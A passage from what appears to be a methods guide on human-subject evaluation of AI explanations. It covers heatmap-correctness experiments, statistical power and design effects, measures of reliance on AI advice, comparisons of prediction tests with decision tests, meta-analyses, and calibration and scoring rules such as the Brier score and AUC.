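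A heatmap over the curve marked the points that mattered to the decision. In the fully correct version, the highlight was centred on the added peak or valley. For the other versions, the researchers shifted it sideways until it covered 85%, 70% (21 of the 30 points) or 55% of the correct stretch. The highlight showed people where to look but not whether they would find a peak or a valley, so the heatmap alone did not give them the answer.

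Two hundred people took part. Each person saw heatmaps of a single level of correctness throughout the 20 training trials and 20 test trials. The standard deviation (SD) in the table measures how widely people's scores spread around the average. Guessing would give an accuracy of .500.

| Overlap with the true feature | Participants | Mean test accuracy | SD | Named the right rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
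| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right, while another group stayed near chance, so the average of 69% describes neither group. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%. Less correct explanations reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than slightly lowering everyone's score.

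Of the 23 participants who predicted well with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the right rule, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. The wrong rules included the overall trend of the curve and the position of the highlighted area. Participants who didn't name the right rule may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the rule, or may have been unable to put an abstract pattern into words.

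At 85% overlap, there was also a mismatch in the opposite direction, as nine of the 17 people who named the right rule got fewer than 16 trials right. This may be because knowing the rule is not enough if the highlight sits slightly off the place where the rule applies. Baer and colleagues also suggest that a passing mention of "peaks" may have counted as a correct answer.

Every group saw some kind of heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether the displaced heatmaps were merely useless or drew people's attention away from the right part of the curve. A group without heatmaps could have settled this.

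The artificial task also limits how far the results apply. The simulated AI was never wrong, so a heatmap that correctly showed which features the AI used also showed which features mattered for the task. If a real model had learned a bad rule, a faithful explanation would point to the wrong features, and Baer and colleagues could not test whether people would notice.

### Enough people to find an effect

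The power of a study is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose they compare two groups with a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction only, at the 5% significance level. The smallest true difference that they have an 80% chance of detecting is then roughly

2.49 × √(SD₁² / n₁ + SD₂² / n₂)

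where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the groups. The 2.49 is the sum of 1.645, the hurdle for significance, and 0.84, the extra distance needed to clear that hurdle four times out of five.

Before the experiment, Baer and colleagues assumed that scores would be spread evenly between 35% and 95%, which gives an SD of 17.3 points. With 50 people per group, the formula gives a detectable difference of 8.6 points. But because of the two clusters, the SD with fully correct heatmaps was 23.7 points. With the actual figures for 100% and 85% overlap, the detectable difference rises to about 10.3 points, which is larger than the observed difference of 6.6. If the true difference is 6.6 points, a study would need about 125 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

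Many studies are far smaller than this one. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 users per study. Twenty-one of the purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer users, and only six of those acknowledged this as a limitation. With 16 people split into two groups and the SD that Baer and colleagues assumed, the smallest detectable difference is about 22 points, which is larger than any difference in their experiment. Significant results from small studies also tend to overestimate the effect, because only unusually large differences reach significance with so few people.

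Peters and colleagues surveyed 220 user studies and found that most did not justify their sample size, according to *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024). Thirteen of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues examined did not report how many people took part. *OpenHEXAI* (2024), a free set of tools for running such studies, estimates how many participants a study needs and what they will cost.

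### Inconclusive is different from no effect

A non-significant result doesn't show that there is no difference, since the study may have been too small to detect one. Baer and colleagues therefore ran two tests on each comparison. The first tested whether accuracy was lower with the less correct heatmaps. The second, a non-inferiority test, checked whether the data could rule out a drop of 10 points or more, where 10 points is two extra mistakes in 20 trials. In the table, a p-value below .05 in the first p column means that accuracy fell, and one below .05 in the second means that any fall was smaller than 10 points.

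| Comparison | Change in points | 95% interval | p for a reduction | p for less than 10 points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −6.6 | −14.8 to +1.7 | .059 | .206 | Inconclusive |
| 70% against 100% | −14.6 | −22.2 to −7.0 | < .001 | .886 | Reduction |
| 55% against 100% | −16.5 | −24.0 to −9.0 | < .001 | .956 | Reduction |
| 70% against 85% | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 | .006 | .267 | Reduction |
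| 55% against 70% | −1.9 | −7.0 to +3.2 | .232 | .001 | No meaningful difference |

Neither test succeeded for 85% against 100% correctness. The interval contains zero, so there may be no reduction, but it also contains losses of more than 10 points, and the best single estimate is a loss of 6.6 points. The failure of the first test therefore doesn't show that 85% correctness is as good as 100%.

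When explanations that were 55% correct were compared with ones that were 70% correct, the second test succeeded, which is evidence that any further loss in accuracy was smaller than 10 points. Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold below which making explanations less correct does little further damage. But the 70% group scored only 54.4%, and people who understand nothing would still score about 50% by guessing. Accuracy could fall only about four more points, so the test was almost certain to rule out a loss of 10. The plateau may only mean that people were already scoring close to chance.

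It is also unclear where such a threshold would be. Scores fell by 6.6 points from 100% to 85% and by a similar 8.1 points from 85% to 70%. Only the second drop was statistically significant, mainly because scores in the 70% group were less spread out.

### Plans and checks

Researchers who analyse their data in many ways will eventually find a significant result by chance. To guard against this, they can preregister the study, which means publishing their hypotheses, sample size, planned tests and rules for excluding people before they collect data. Baer and colleagues preregistered the five comparisons in the table. They considered their analysis of people who predicted well but named the wrong rule exploratory, so a new study is needed to confirm its result.

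Preregistration also helps readers check a paper's claims. Spitzer and colleagues predicted in their preregistration that wrong explanations would leave people worse at the task once the AI was gone. The paper's summary reports such an effect, but their test of the prediction did not support it.

A comprehension check tests whether people have understood the task. Baer and colleagues excluded anyone who failed it twice. They ran the check before assigning people to groups, which matters because exclusions after that point can distort the comparison. For example, if a confusing explanation makes the weakest participants give up, the group that saw it will look better than it should.

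An attention check catches people who click through without reading. Spitzer and colleagues, for instance, told participants to select "Likely" for one item in a questionnaire. But someone can pass such a check and still ignore the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that its data contradicted the initial assumption that participants would read every explanation in detail. If an explanation adds 10 points for those who read it and half the participants don't, the average gain is only 5 points, and detecting it takes four times as many people as it would if everyone read the explanation. It helps to ask participants afterwards what they noticed. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 23 of the 200 participants described the heatmap but not the curve beneath it.

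### Comparing people with each other or with themselves

Baer and colleagues used a between-person design, in which each participant saw only one level of correctness. Morrison and colleagues used a within-person design, in which everyone saw both right and wrong explanations. A within-person design needs fewer people, because differences in general ability cancel out. If people's scores in two conditions correlate at 0.5, then 50 people who do both conditions give as precise a comparison as two groups of 100.

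The drawback is that people can't unlearn what one condition has taught them. Someone who has worked out the rule from correct heatmaps will still know it when the heatmaps get worse. Someone who has caught a few wrong explanations may start to doubt the right ones. Varying the order spreads these effects across the conditions but doesn't remove them, and Hase and Bansal kept the order fixed. For tests of what people learn from explanations, a between-person design is usually safer, even though it needs more participants.

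### Why 400 answers can be worth only 250

Suppose 100 people answer four questions each, and all four of a person's answers come from the same condition. That makes 400 answers, but they are not 400 independent pieces of evidence. Someone who gets one question right is more likely to get the others right too, because she is attentive or good at the task. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

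design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the number of answers per person and *r* is the correlation between answers from the same person. With four answers and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6. The 400 answers therefore carry as much information as 400 / 1.6 = 250 independent ones. Treating them as 400 independent answers makes the confidence interval about a fifth too narrow and produces statistically significant differences too often.

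Each extra question per person adds less information than the one before. With ten questions each, the same 100 people give 1,000 answers, which are worth about 357 independent answers. That figure cannot exceed 500, however many questions they answer. Recruiting more people is more effective. If 200 people answer two questions each, they also give 400 answers, but these are worth about 333 independent ones.

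The simplest remedy is to give each person a single score, as Baer and colleagues did, and to compare 51 scores with 51 instead of 1,020 answers with 1,020. The alternative is a mixed-effects model, which keeps the individual answers but includes a term for each person:

log-odds of a right answer = baseline + effect of the explanation + person + question

Log-odds are probabilities on a stretched scale without upper or lower limits. The person term is higher for people who generally do well, and the question term is higher for easy questions. Statisticians call these terms random effects because the model treats the study's participants and questions as random draws from larger populations. Spitzer and colleagues included a random effect for participants in one of their analyses. Lukassen and colleagues included one for each of their 60 cases because the same cases appeared in every condition.

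Researchers often leave the question term out of their statistical model, although questions vary as much as people do. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, all participants judged the same four problems, so differences between groups could not come from differences in problem difficulty. But an explanation that helps with those four problems may not help with others, and recruiting more participants would not show whether it does. If the benefit of an explanation differs between questions, the statistical model should include that variation too, and the study needs enough questions to estimate it.

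## Asking people to make decisions with the AI's advice

A loan officer may predict the bank's model well and still approve the wrong applications, so experimenters who want to know whether explanations improve decisions have to ask people to make them. In the usual experiment, the officer reads an application and makes a decision, sees the model's recommendation with or without an explanation, and then decides again. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, with the person as judge and the AI as advisor. The difference between the officer's two decisions shows the effect of the advice. To measure what the explanations added, experimenters compare officers who saw them with officers who saw only recommendations.

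### Eight possible outcomes

The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. The table lists them with invented counts for two officers who judge the same 20 applications. Their first decisions are identical, and only officer B sees explanations.

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Usual name | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
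| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | 3 | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | 3 | 1 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | 8 | 8 |

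Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The advice is wrong on six of the 20 applications. Officer A follows it on three of those six, so her over-reliance is 50%. Officer B follows it on five, so B's over-reliance is 83%. On the 14 applications where the advice is right, A rejects it three times and B rejects it once, so their under-reliance is 21% and 7%.

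These rates ignore the first decision, and so they blame the advice for too much. On two applications, both officers had made the AI's mistake before they saw its recommendation. Two newer measures count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first:

relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong decision to right advice / cases with a wrong first decision and right advice

relative self-reliance = right decisions kept against wrong advice / cases with a right first decision and wrong advice

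Higher is better for both measures. Officer A has a relative AI reliance of 3/6 (50%) and a relative self-reliance of 3/4 (75%). Officer B has 5/6 (83%) and 1/4 (25%). The explanations made officer B follow the AI more often, whether the AI was right or wrong. A study that measured only accuracy would find that the explanations had no effect, because both officers went from 12 right decisions to 14.

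*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) reports a similar result. In the experiment, 274 participants identified birds in 12 photographs with the help of an AI that identified seven correctly. Some participants saw the parts of each photograph that influenced the AI, some saw similar pictures from its training data, and some saw both.

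| Explanation | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 88.8% | 66.9% |
| Highlighted features | 33.1% | 83.7% | 65.5% |
| Similar examples | 49.0% | 79.3% | 65.4% |
| Both | 50.4% | 72.7% | 63.4% |

People who saw examples accepted correct advice more often than people who saw only highlighted features. But they gave up more of their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation.

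Casolin and colleagues calculated each person's rates separately and then averaged them. Pooling all the cases would give more weight to people who make more initial mistakes. If one officer makes a single mistake and ignores the right advice, while another makes three and accepts the right advice each time, the pooled relative AI reliance is 75%, but the average of the two officers' rates is 50%. But someone who never disagrees with the AI has no rate to average, so Casolin and colleagues entered 50% for these people, which pulls every group's average towards 50%.

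Papers also use the same word for different measures. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) leaves out cases where the person and the AI agreed at first, so officer A's over-reliance would be 25% by its definition instead of 50%. Readers therefore have to check what each paper divided by before comparing results. A review of such measures, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), notes that there is still little research on whether they are valid across domains.

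When the answer is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|

Suppose someone values a flat at $1.0 million, sees a model's prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million. The weight is the $0.2 million they moved divided by the initial gap of $0.4 million, or 0.5. Complete acceptance would give 1. The measure separates people who moved towards the advice from people who were close to it all along. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used it in the third of their apartment experiments, with about 1,000 people. They found no meaningful difference in weight between a two-feature model with visible coefficients and an eight-feature model with hidden ones.

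### Whether deciding first changes the result

All three of these newer measures require a two-step procedure, in which people decide before seeing the advice and again afterwards. In a one-step procedure, people see the advice from the start and decide once. If committing to an answer changes how people treat advice, the two procedures could give different results for the same explanation.

Until recently, the evidence suggested that people were more critical of an AI's advice if they made their own decision before seeing it. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) cites three earlier comparisons. In one, veterinary radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often. In another, deciding first improved accuracy, and in the third it reduced over-reliance.

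Their own experiment found the opposite. The 298 participants imagined working in a university's student support office and used 15 real student records to judge who would graduate and who would drop out. A simulated AI advised them and was wrong about four students. About half the participants made a first decision before seeing the advice, and the rest did not. About half of each group also saw the three facts that best supported the AI's prediction.

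Deciding first made people more likely to accept wrong advice. The odds were about 1.6 times as high (p = .001), so someone who would otherwise have accepted 40% of wrong recommendations would accept about 51%. Explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to a second view. But everyone saw the same four wrong recommendations, which is little evidence for a general claim about wrong advice. Participants' mistakes also had no real consequences.

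The apartment experiments give weak evidence of an effect in the other direction. In the third one, people gave their own estimates before they knew there was a model. Those who then saw its coefficients corrected its mistakes better than people had in the first two experiments. But this is a comparison across experiments that also differed in other ways.

The procedure also affected how much people said they trusted the AI. On a five-point scale, people who decided first trusted the AI more with explanations (3.34) than without (3.20). In the one-step procedure, they trusted it less with explanations (3.09) than without (3.25). Testing only one procedure would have given a misleading answer about explanations and trust. Spillner and colleagues therefore recommend testing an explanation in the procedure its users will follow. This is sound advice, but researchers who follow it for a one-step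 system can't use measures that need a first decision.

Asking people how much they trust or rely on the AI would not replace observing their decisions. In Spillner and colleagues' study, reported trust correlated only weakly with how often participants agreed with the AI (r = .25). In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reported reliance correlated more strongly with how often people followed the advice (r = .425), but it still accounted for only 18% of the variation.

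### One AI, two tests

If prediction tests gave the same results as decision tests, researchers could use whichever was easier to run. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested one simulated AI both ways to check whether the results matched. (A proxy task is a simpler task that stands in for the real one.) The AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on 24 plates of food, using a photograph of each, and got 18 right.

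The researchers created two kinds of explanation. One showed four plates that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Either kind could reveal a mistake by the AI. For a plate of churros with chocolate, the similar plates showed sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and for a plate with apples and beets, the ingredient list included avocado and bacon. Each participant who saw explanations got one kind for 12 plates and the other kind for the other 12.

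In the prediction test, 183 people saw each plate, its true fat content and the explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision test, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 18 worked alone, 19 saw the AI's recommendation and 65 saw the recommendation with an explanation.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction test: predictions that were right | 64% | 64% |
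| Prediction test: people who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Decision test: right decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision test: right decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Decision test: people who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |

People preferred similar plates when they had to predict the AI's answers and ingredient lists when they had to decide, and their trust followed the same pattern. Similar plates had a 15-point advantage in helping people catch the AI's mistakes (p = .01), which wasn't apparent from the prediction scores. Because the AI was wrong about only a quarter of the plates, overall accuracy differed little, at about 74% with similar plates and 73% with ingredient lists.

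People were right 46% of the time alone, 68% with the AI's recommendations and 74% with explanations as well. They would have scored 75% by copying the AI every time. Buçinca and colleagues report the improvement from adding explanations as significant (p = .02), but their test treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. A correlation of just 0.05 between answers from the same person would make that improvement non-significant. It is somewhat reassuring that they repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results.

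Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to effort. Participants in the prediction test rated the ingredient lists as more demanding. They had to work through the explanations to do the task, so they may have preferred the easier kind. In the decision test, participants could skip the explanation and accept the recommendation, and they may have taken a demanding explanation as a sign of a competent AI.

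A small follow-up fits this account. Eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention to the explanations. Eight of them preferred the similar plates, as in the prediction test. But if people had no preference, at least eight of 11 would still choose the similar plates by chance about one time in nine.

The two tests also differed in more than attention. People in the prediction test knew the true fat content, and the explanations they saw did not state the AI's answer. Either difference could have changed which explanation seemed more useful.

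### The dispute over prediction tests

Critics of prediction tests cite this experiment. They argue that such tests force people to study the AI, whereas real users have a job to do and choose how much attention to give it. An explanation could therefore do well in these tests even if people working at a bank wouldn't read it.

Defenders regard prediction as a minimum requirement for understanding, an idea Colin and colleagues put in the title of their paper, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. People who cannot predict an AI while studying its explanations closely are unlikely to understand it better when they are busy. On this view, a prediction test can rule out a bad explanation, but passing the test does not show that an explanation will help anyone decide.

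The apartment experiments support the critics' conclusion but not their reason for it. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those who had a model guessed its prediction for each apartment, saw the actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves, so they had just been thinking about the model when they decided. Yet being better at predicting the simple, transparent model did not make people follow it more closely, even though copying it exactly would have made their estimates for ordinary apartments more accurate on average. A lack of attention therefore cannot fully explain the gap between predicting and deciding.

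People may have understood the model but been unable to tell how good its predictions were. Someone who knows that a model adds $350,000 for each bathroom can work out its prediction for a flat, but to know whether to accept that prediction, she also needs to know what a bathroom is worth.

The minimum requirement also looks doubtful, at least for some purposes. In the nutrition experiment, people could predict the AI equally well with either explanation but caught more of its mistakes with one of them. Someone who sees the AI offer fries as a match for churros can reject its recommendation without being able to predict its next one. Prediction matters more when people have to anticipate the AI's behaviour, for example when a bank decides which applications a model may handle unsupervised. A study should therefore use a prediction test for claims about anticipating the system and a decision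 test for claims about using its advice.

Casolin and colleagues gave the same people both tests. After the 12 decisions, participants predicted the AI's answers for four new photographs with the explanations in view. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was high-quality, people who saw examples predicted its answer correctly about 34 percentage points more often than people who saw highlighted features. Yet examples had not made people better at resisting wrong advice. The result is suggestive at most, because each combination of right or wrong answer and high- or low-quality explanation was tested with only one photograph. Casolin and colleagues point out that participants may have worked out what the AI was predicting without knowing why. In a high-quality explanation, both examples showed the species the AI had named, so people could match the pictures.

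Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that realistic tests take time and money and may slow innovation, and they call for cheaper tests that correctly predict results in real use. Their own decision test was also some way from real use, because participants did not have to eat the food they made decisions about.

### Averages over many experiments

Single experiments disagree, so it helps to look at their average result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. There are more effect sizes than experiments because many experiments tested several conditions or used several measures. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

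People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Explanations made no significant difference to either result:

| | Effect sizes | Gain over people alone | Difference from the better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 142 | +0.62 | −0.25 |
| Without explanations | 228 | +0.65 | −0.21 |

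According to *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), an earlier meta-analysis also found no significant difference between decisions with and without explanations.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to emphasize explanations less. Their data support a narrower conclusion, that adding an explanation has not reliably improved decisions. The table mostly compares different experiments, and those with explanations may have used different tasks or AIs from those without. The average effect could also be close to zero because some explanations help and others harm. And the analysis measured performance, so it cannot show whether people understood the AI better.

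By contrast, a newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found that people gained more from an AI that gave explanations (p = .002). It used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. The change from the earlier result could be real, since a language model's explanation often includes facts that help with the task. But the researchers tested many characteristics of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe these results as exploratory. The comparison is also still between different experiments.

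Experiments that assign explanations at random avoid that last problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. The explanations did not help people tell right advice from wrong. People overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), so the gain came from following right advice more often. An explanation that only makes people more willing to follow the AI will improve their decisions if the AI is usually right when they disagree with it, and worsen them if it is usually wrong.

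### Explanations that do help

The clearest successes come from explanations that make the advice easy to check. Casolin and colleagues summarise five studies from the research group behind the maze task, in which the explanation traced the AI's route. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they were easier to understand, and people made more use of them when good performance paid more. The researchers theorise that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the consequences of a mistake. This would also explain why so many explanations have no effect, since checking some of them takes as much work as doing the task alone.

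Srinivasan and Thomason varied when people saw an explanation. Their participants were laypeople answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses from written symptoms. For each of 30 questions, participants made a decision, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, decided again, learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

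The researchers therefore tried to counteract the errors that very low or very high trust encourages. When someone's trust fell below 5, the AI gave reasons for its answer. When it rose above 8, the AI gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. They tested each kind of explanation separately, with 30 laypeople or 20 doctors in each group:

| | Reasons for the answer, at low trust | Reasons against the answer, at high trust |
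|---|---|---|
| Error targeted | Under-reliance, down 13–31% | Over-reliance, down 10–23% |
| Total inappropriate reliance | Down 9–38% | Down 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | Up 10–19% | Up 8–20% |

The ranges cover science questions with a well-calibrated AI, science questions with an overconfident AI, and diagnoses. Showing the same explanations all the time helped less, and showing the doctors supporting reasons on every case made them less accurate.

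The headline 38% reduction applies only to moments when a person's trust was low and the person and the AI disagreed at first. It is a reduction in total inappropriate reliance, which is the sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates, so it does not mean 38% fewer wrong decisions. The explanations could also change people's trust, so the low-trust moments in one group may have involved different people or harder questions than those in the other.

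Part of the benefit may come from slowing people down. In another experiment, making people with high trust wait ten seconds before their final decision reduced over-reliance, even when they saw no explanation. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not help, so the supporting reasons probably did more than cause a delay.

The method also worked with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, which wrote its own reasons. When trust was low or high, people who saw these reasons made the right final decision 67.8% of the time, compared with 58.4% for people who saw no reasons.

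The method would be harder to use outside the laboratory, because it requires knowing how much the user trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer this from the interaction, including how often the AI had recently been right. Their best estimate correlated only moderately with the trust people reported (r = .51), and none of their estimates was good at identifying moments of low or high trust. Users could rate their trust after every decision, as the participants did in the experiment. But the participants also learned the right answer each time, whereas a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a customer repays.

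## Measuring whether people's confidence matches the facts

Srinivasan and Thomason's participants rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, but nobody can check whether a 7 was correct. If a loan officer instead gives the model's recommendation a 70% chance of being right, researchers can collect many such estimates and count how often the recommendations were right. This works only if the study is clear about what people are confident of.

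### Confident of what?

Studies often mix up people's confidence that the AI is right with their confidence in their own predictions of what it will do. Suppose a loan officer has noticed that the model refuses almost everyone under 25. When a creditworthy 22-year-old applies, she may be 95% sure that the model will refuse him and only 10% sure that a refusal would be right. If a questionnaire asks how confident she is "in the AI", she could reasonably give a high or a low answer. The confusion does most harm when an explanation reveals that the model follows a bad rule. People should then become surer of what the model will do and less sure that it is right, so their answers to a question that blends the two might not change.

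To measure people's confidence that the AI is right, the experimenter shows them its recommendation and asks for the probability, from 0 to 100%, that it is correct. To measure their confidence in their own predictions of what the AI will recommend, she hides the recommendation and asks for the probability that the model will approve the application. An answer of 80% is a prediction of approval with 80% confidence, and 30% is a prediction of refusal with 70% confidence. She can check a prediction immediately by running the model, but she needs to know the correct answer to check whether a recommendation was right.

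In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, a guide for experimental economists, Healy recommends asking people about one randomly chosen case instead of a share of cases. Someone asked what share of applications the model gets right may think 60% is the most likely figure but 40% or 80% is quite possible, so it is unclear which number she should report.

Many studies use a rating scale instead, for example from 1 ("not at all confident") to 5 ("very confident"). Calibration compares a stated probability with how often people are right, and a 4 is not a probability. People who answer 4 and are right 70% of the time are calibrated if they mean 70%, but overconfident if they mean 90%. Researchers can assume a probability for each point on the scale, but they have no agreed way to convert them. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) notes that some studies treat 75% as high confidence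 and others as medium.

A rating scale can still show whether higher confidence goes with more right answers. Lukassen and colleagues ran energy-forecast experiments with language models as readers. In the baseline condition, answers rated 4 for confidence were right less often than answers rated 3, which is a failure whatever probabilities the ratings stand for. The researchers also found that average confidence in wrong answers rose from 3.46 to 3.90 when the readers had the fullest explanations, which they call overconfidence. But nobody knows what probability 3.90 represents, and confidence matched accuracy slightly better with those explanations than without them.

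### Two officers who are right equally often

Good confidence requires discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a system that states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers are wrong.

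Suppose two loan officers, Ruth and Dan, each predict what the bank's model will do with 20 applications. Both get 14 right, including nine of the ten easy cases and five of the ten hard ones. Ruth states 90% confidence in the easy cases and 50% in the hard ones, which matches how often she is right. Dan states 100% and 80%, both higher than his accuracy.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probability and what happened:

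Brier score = average of (*p* − *y*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability that a prediction is right, and *y* is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Ruth scores 0.17 and Dan 0.22.

Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, sets out a standard way to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

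To calculate them, researchers group the predictions by stated probability. Let *N* be the number of predictions and *a* the share of them that were right. In group *k*, let *n*ₖ be the number of predictions, *p*ₖ the stated probability and *a*ₖ the share that were right. Then, summing over the groups:

reliability = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × (*p*ₖ − *a*ₖ)²

resolution = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × (*a*ₖ − *a*)²

uncertainty = *a* × (1 − *a*)

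Reliability measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better, despite the name. Resolution is higher when accuracy varies more between confidence levels. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy.

Expected calibration error (ECE) also measures miscalibration, but without squaring the distances:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*p*ₖ − *a*ₖ|

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC). Researchers pair every right prediction with every wrong one and count how often the right one had the higher confidence:

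AUC = (pairs in which the right one had higher confidence + half of the ties) / all pairs

An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Ruth's 14 right and six wrong predictions make 84 pairs of one right and one wrong prediction. She was more confident in the right prediction in 45 pairs and equally confident in both in 34. Each tie counts as half, so her AUC is 62/84, or 0.74.

| | Ruth | Dan | Someone who always says 70% |
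|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

Dan's overconfidence gives him a worse Brier score than someone who says 70% every time. But he can tell which of his predictions are less likely to be right as well as Ruth can. A colleague who learned to read his 100% as 90% and his 80% as 50% would get the same information from him as from Ruth. If he said 70% every time, the colleague couldn't tell which predictions were less likely to be right, however they adjusted the number.

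When confidence has an AUC in the 0.70s, using it to filter out wrong answers can also remove many right ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a language model that was wrong 25% of the time and whose confidence had an AUC of 0.71. Withholding enough of its least confident answers to cut the error rate to 5% also discarded 52% of its right answers.

### Traps in the calculation

People's Brier score can improve even if their confidence has become no more informative. For example, if explanations raise the accuracy of people's predictions from 60% to 80%, the score's uncertainty component falls from 0.24 to 0.16, which can improve the total on its own. Studies of explanations should therefore report the score's components as well as the total.

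Resolution is also flawed because it ignores whether higher confidence goes with being right or being wrong. Someone who says 0% whenever she is right and 100% whenever she is wrong gets the highest possible resolution, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out, but her AUC would be 0.

When people can give any number from 0 to 100, researchers have to sort the answers into bins, such as 80–90%, and the choice of bins affects the result. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted calibration for rain forecasts in Niamey, the capital of Niger, and got very different results with nine, ten and eleven bins. Their proposed method uses the data to choose the bins. It sorts the answers by stated confidence and merges neighbouring groups whenever the more confident group was right less often, until accuracy never falls as confidence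 rises. Their margins of error assume that cases are independent, but several answers from one person are not.

Calibration also takes a lot of data to measure. Someone who has an 80% chance of being right on each of ten questions, and says so, will still get six or fewer right about 12% of the time. Researchers therefore often pool answers from many people, but pooling can hide individuals' miscalibration. If half the participants are right 60% of the time when they say 80%, and the other half are always right when they say 80%, the pooled answers will look perfectly calibrated.

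### Why honest answers should score best

Participants paid for good probabilities may learn to exaggerate their confidence if the payment rule is badly chosen. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, and Dan believes that a prediction has an 80% chance of being right. If he says 80%, his penalty is 0.2 when the prediction is right and 0.8 when it is wrong, which averages 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If he says 100%, his average penalty is only 0.20.

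Squaring the distance removes this temptation. Honesty now costs Dan 0.16 on average, and saying either 100% or 60% costs 0.20. In general, if someone believes that the probability is *b* and reports *q*, the expected penalty is

*b* × (1 − *q*)² + (1 − *b*) × *q*² = (*q* − *b*)² + *b* × (1 − *b*)

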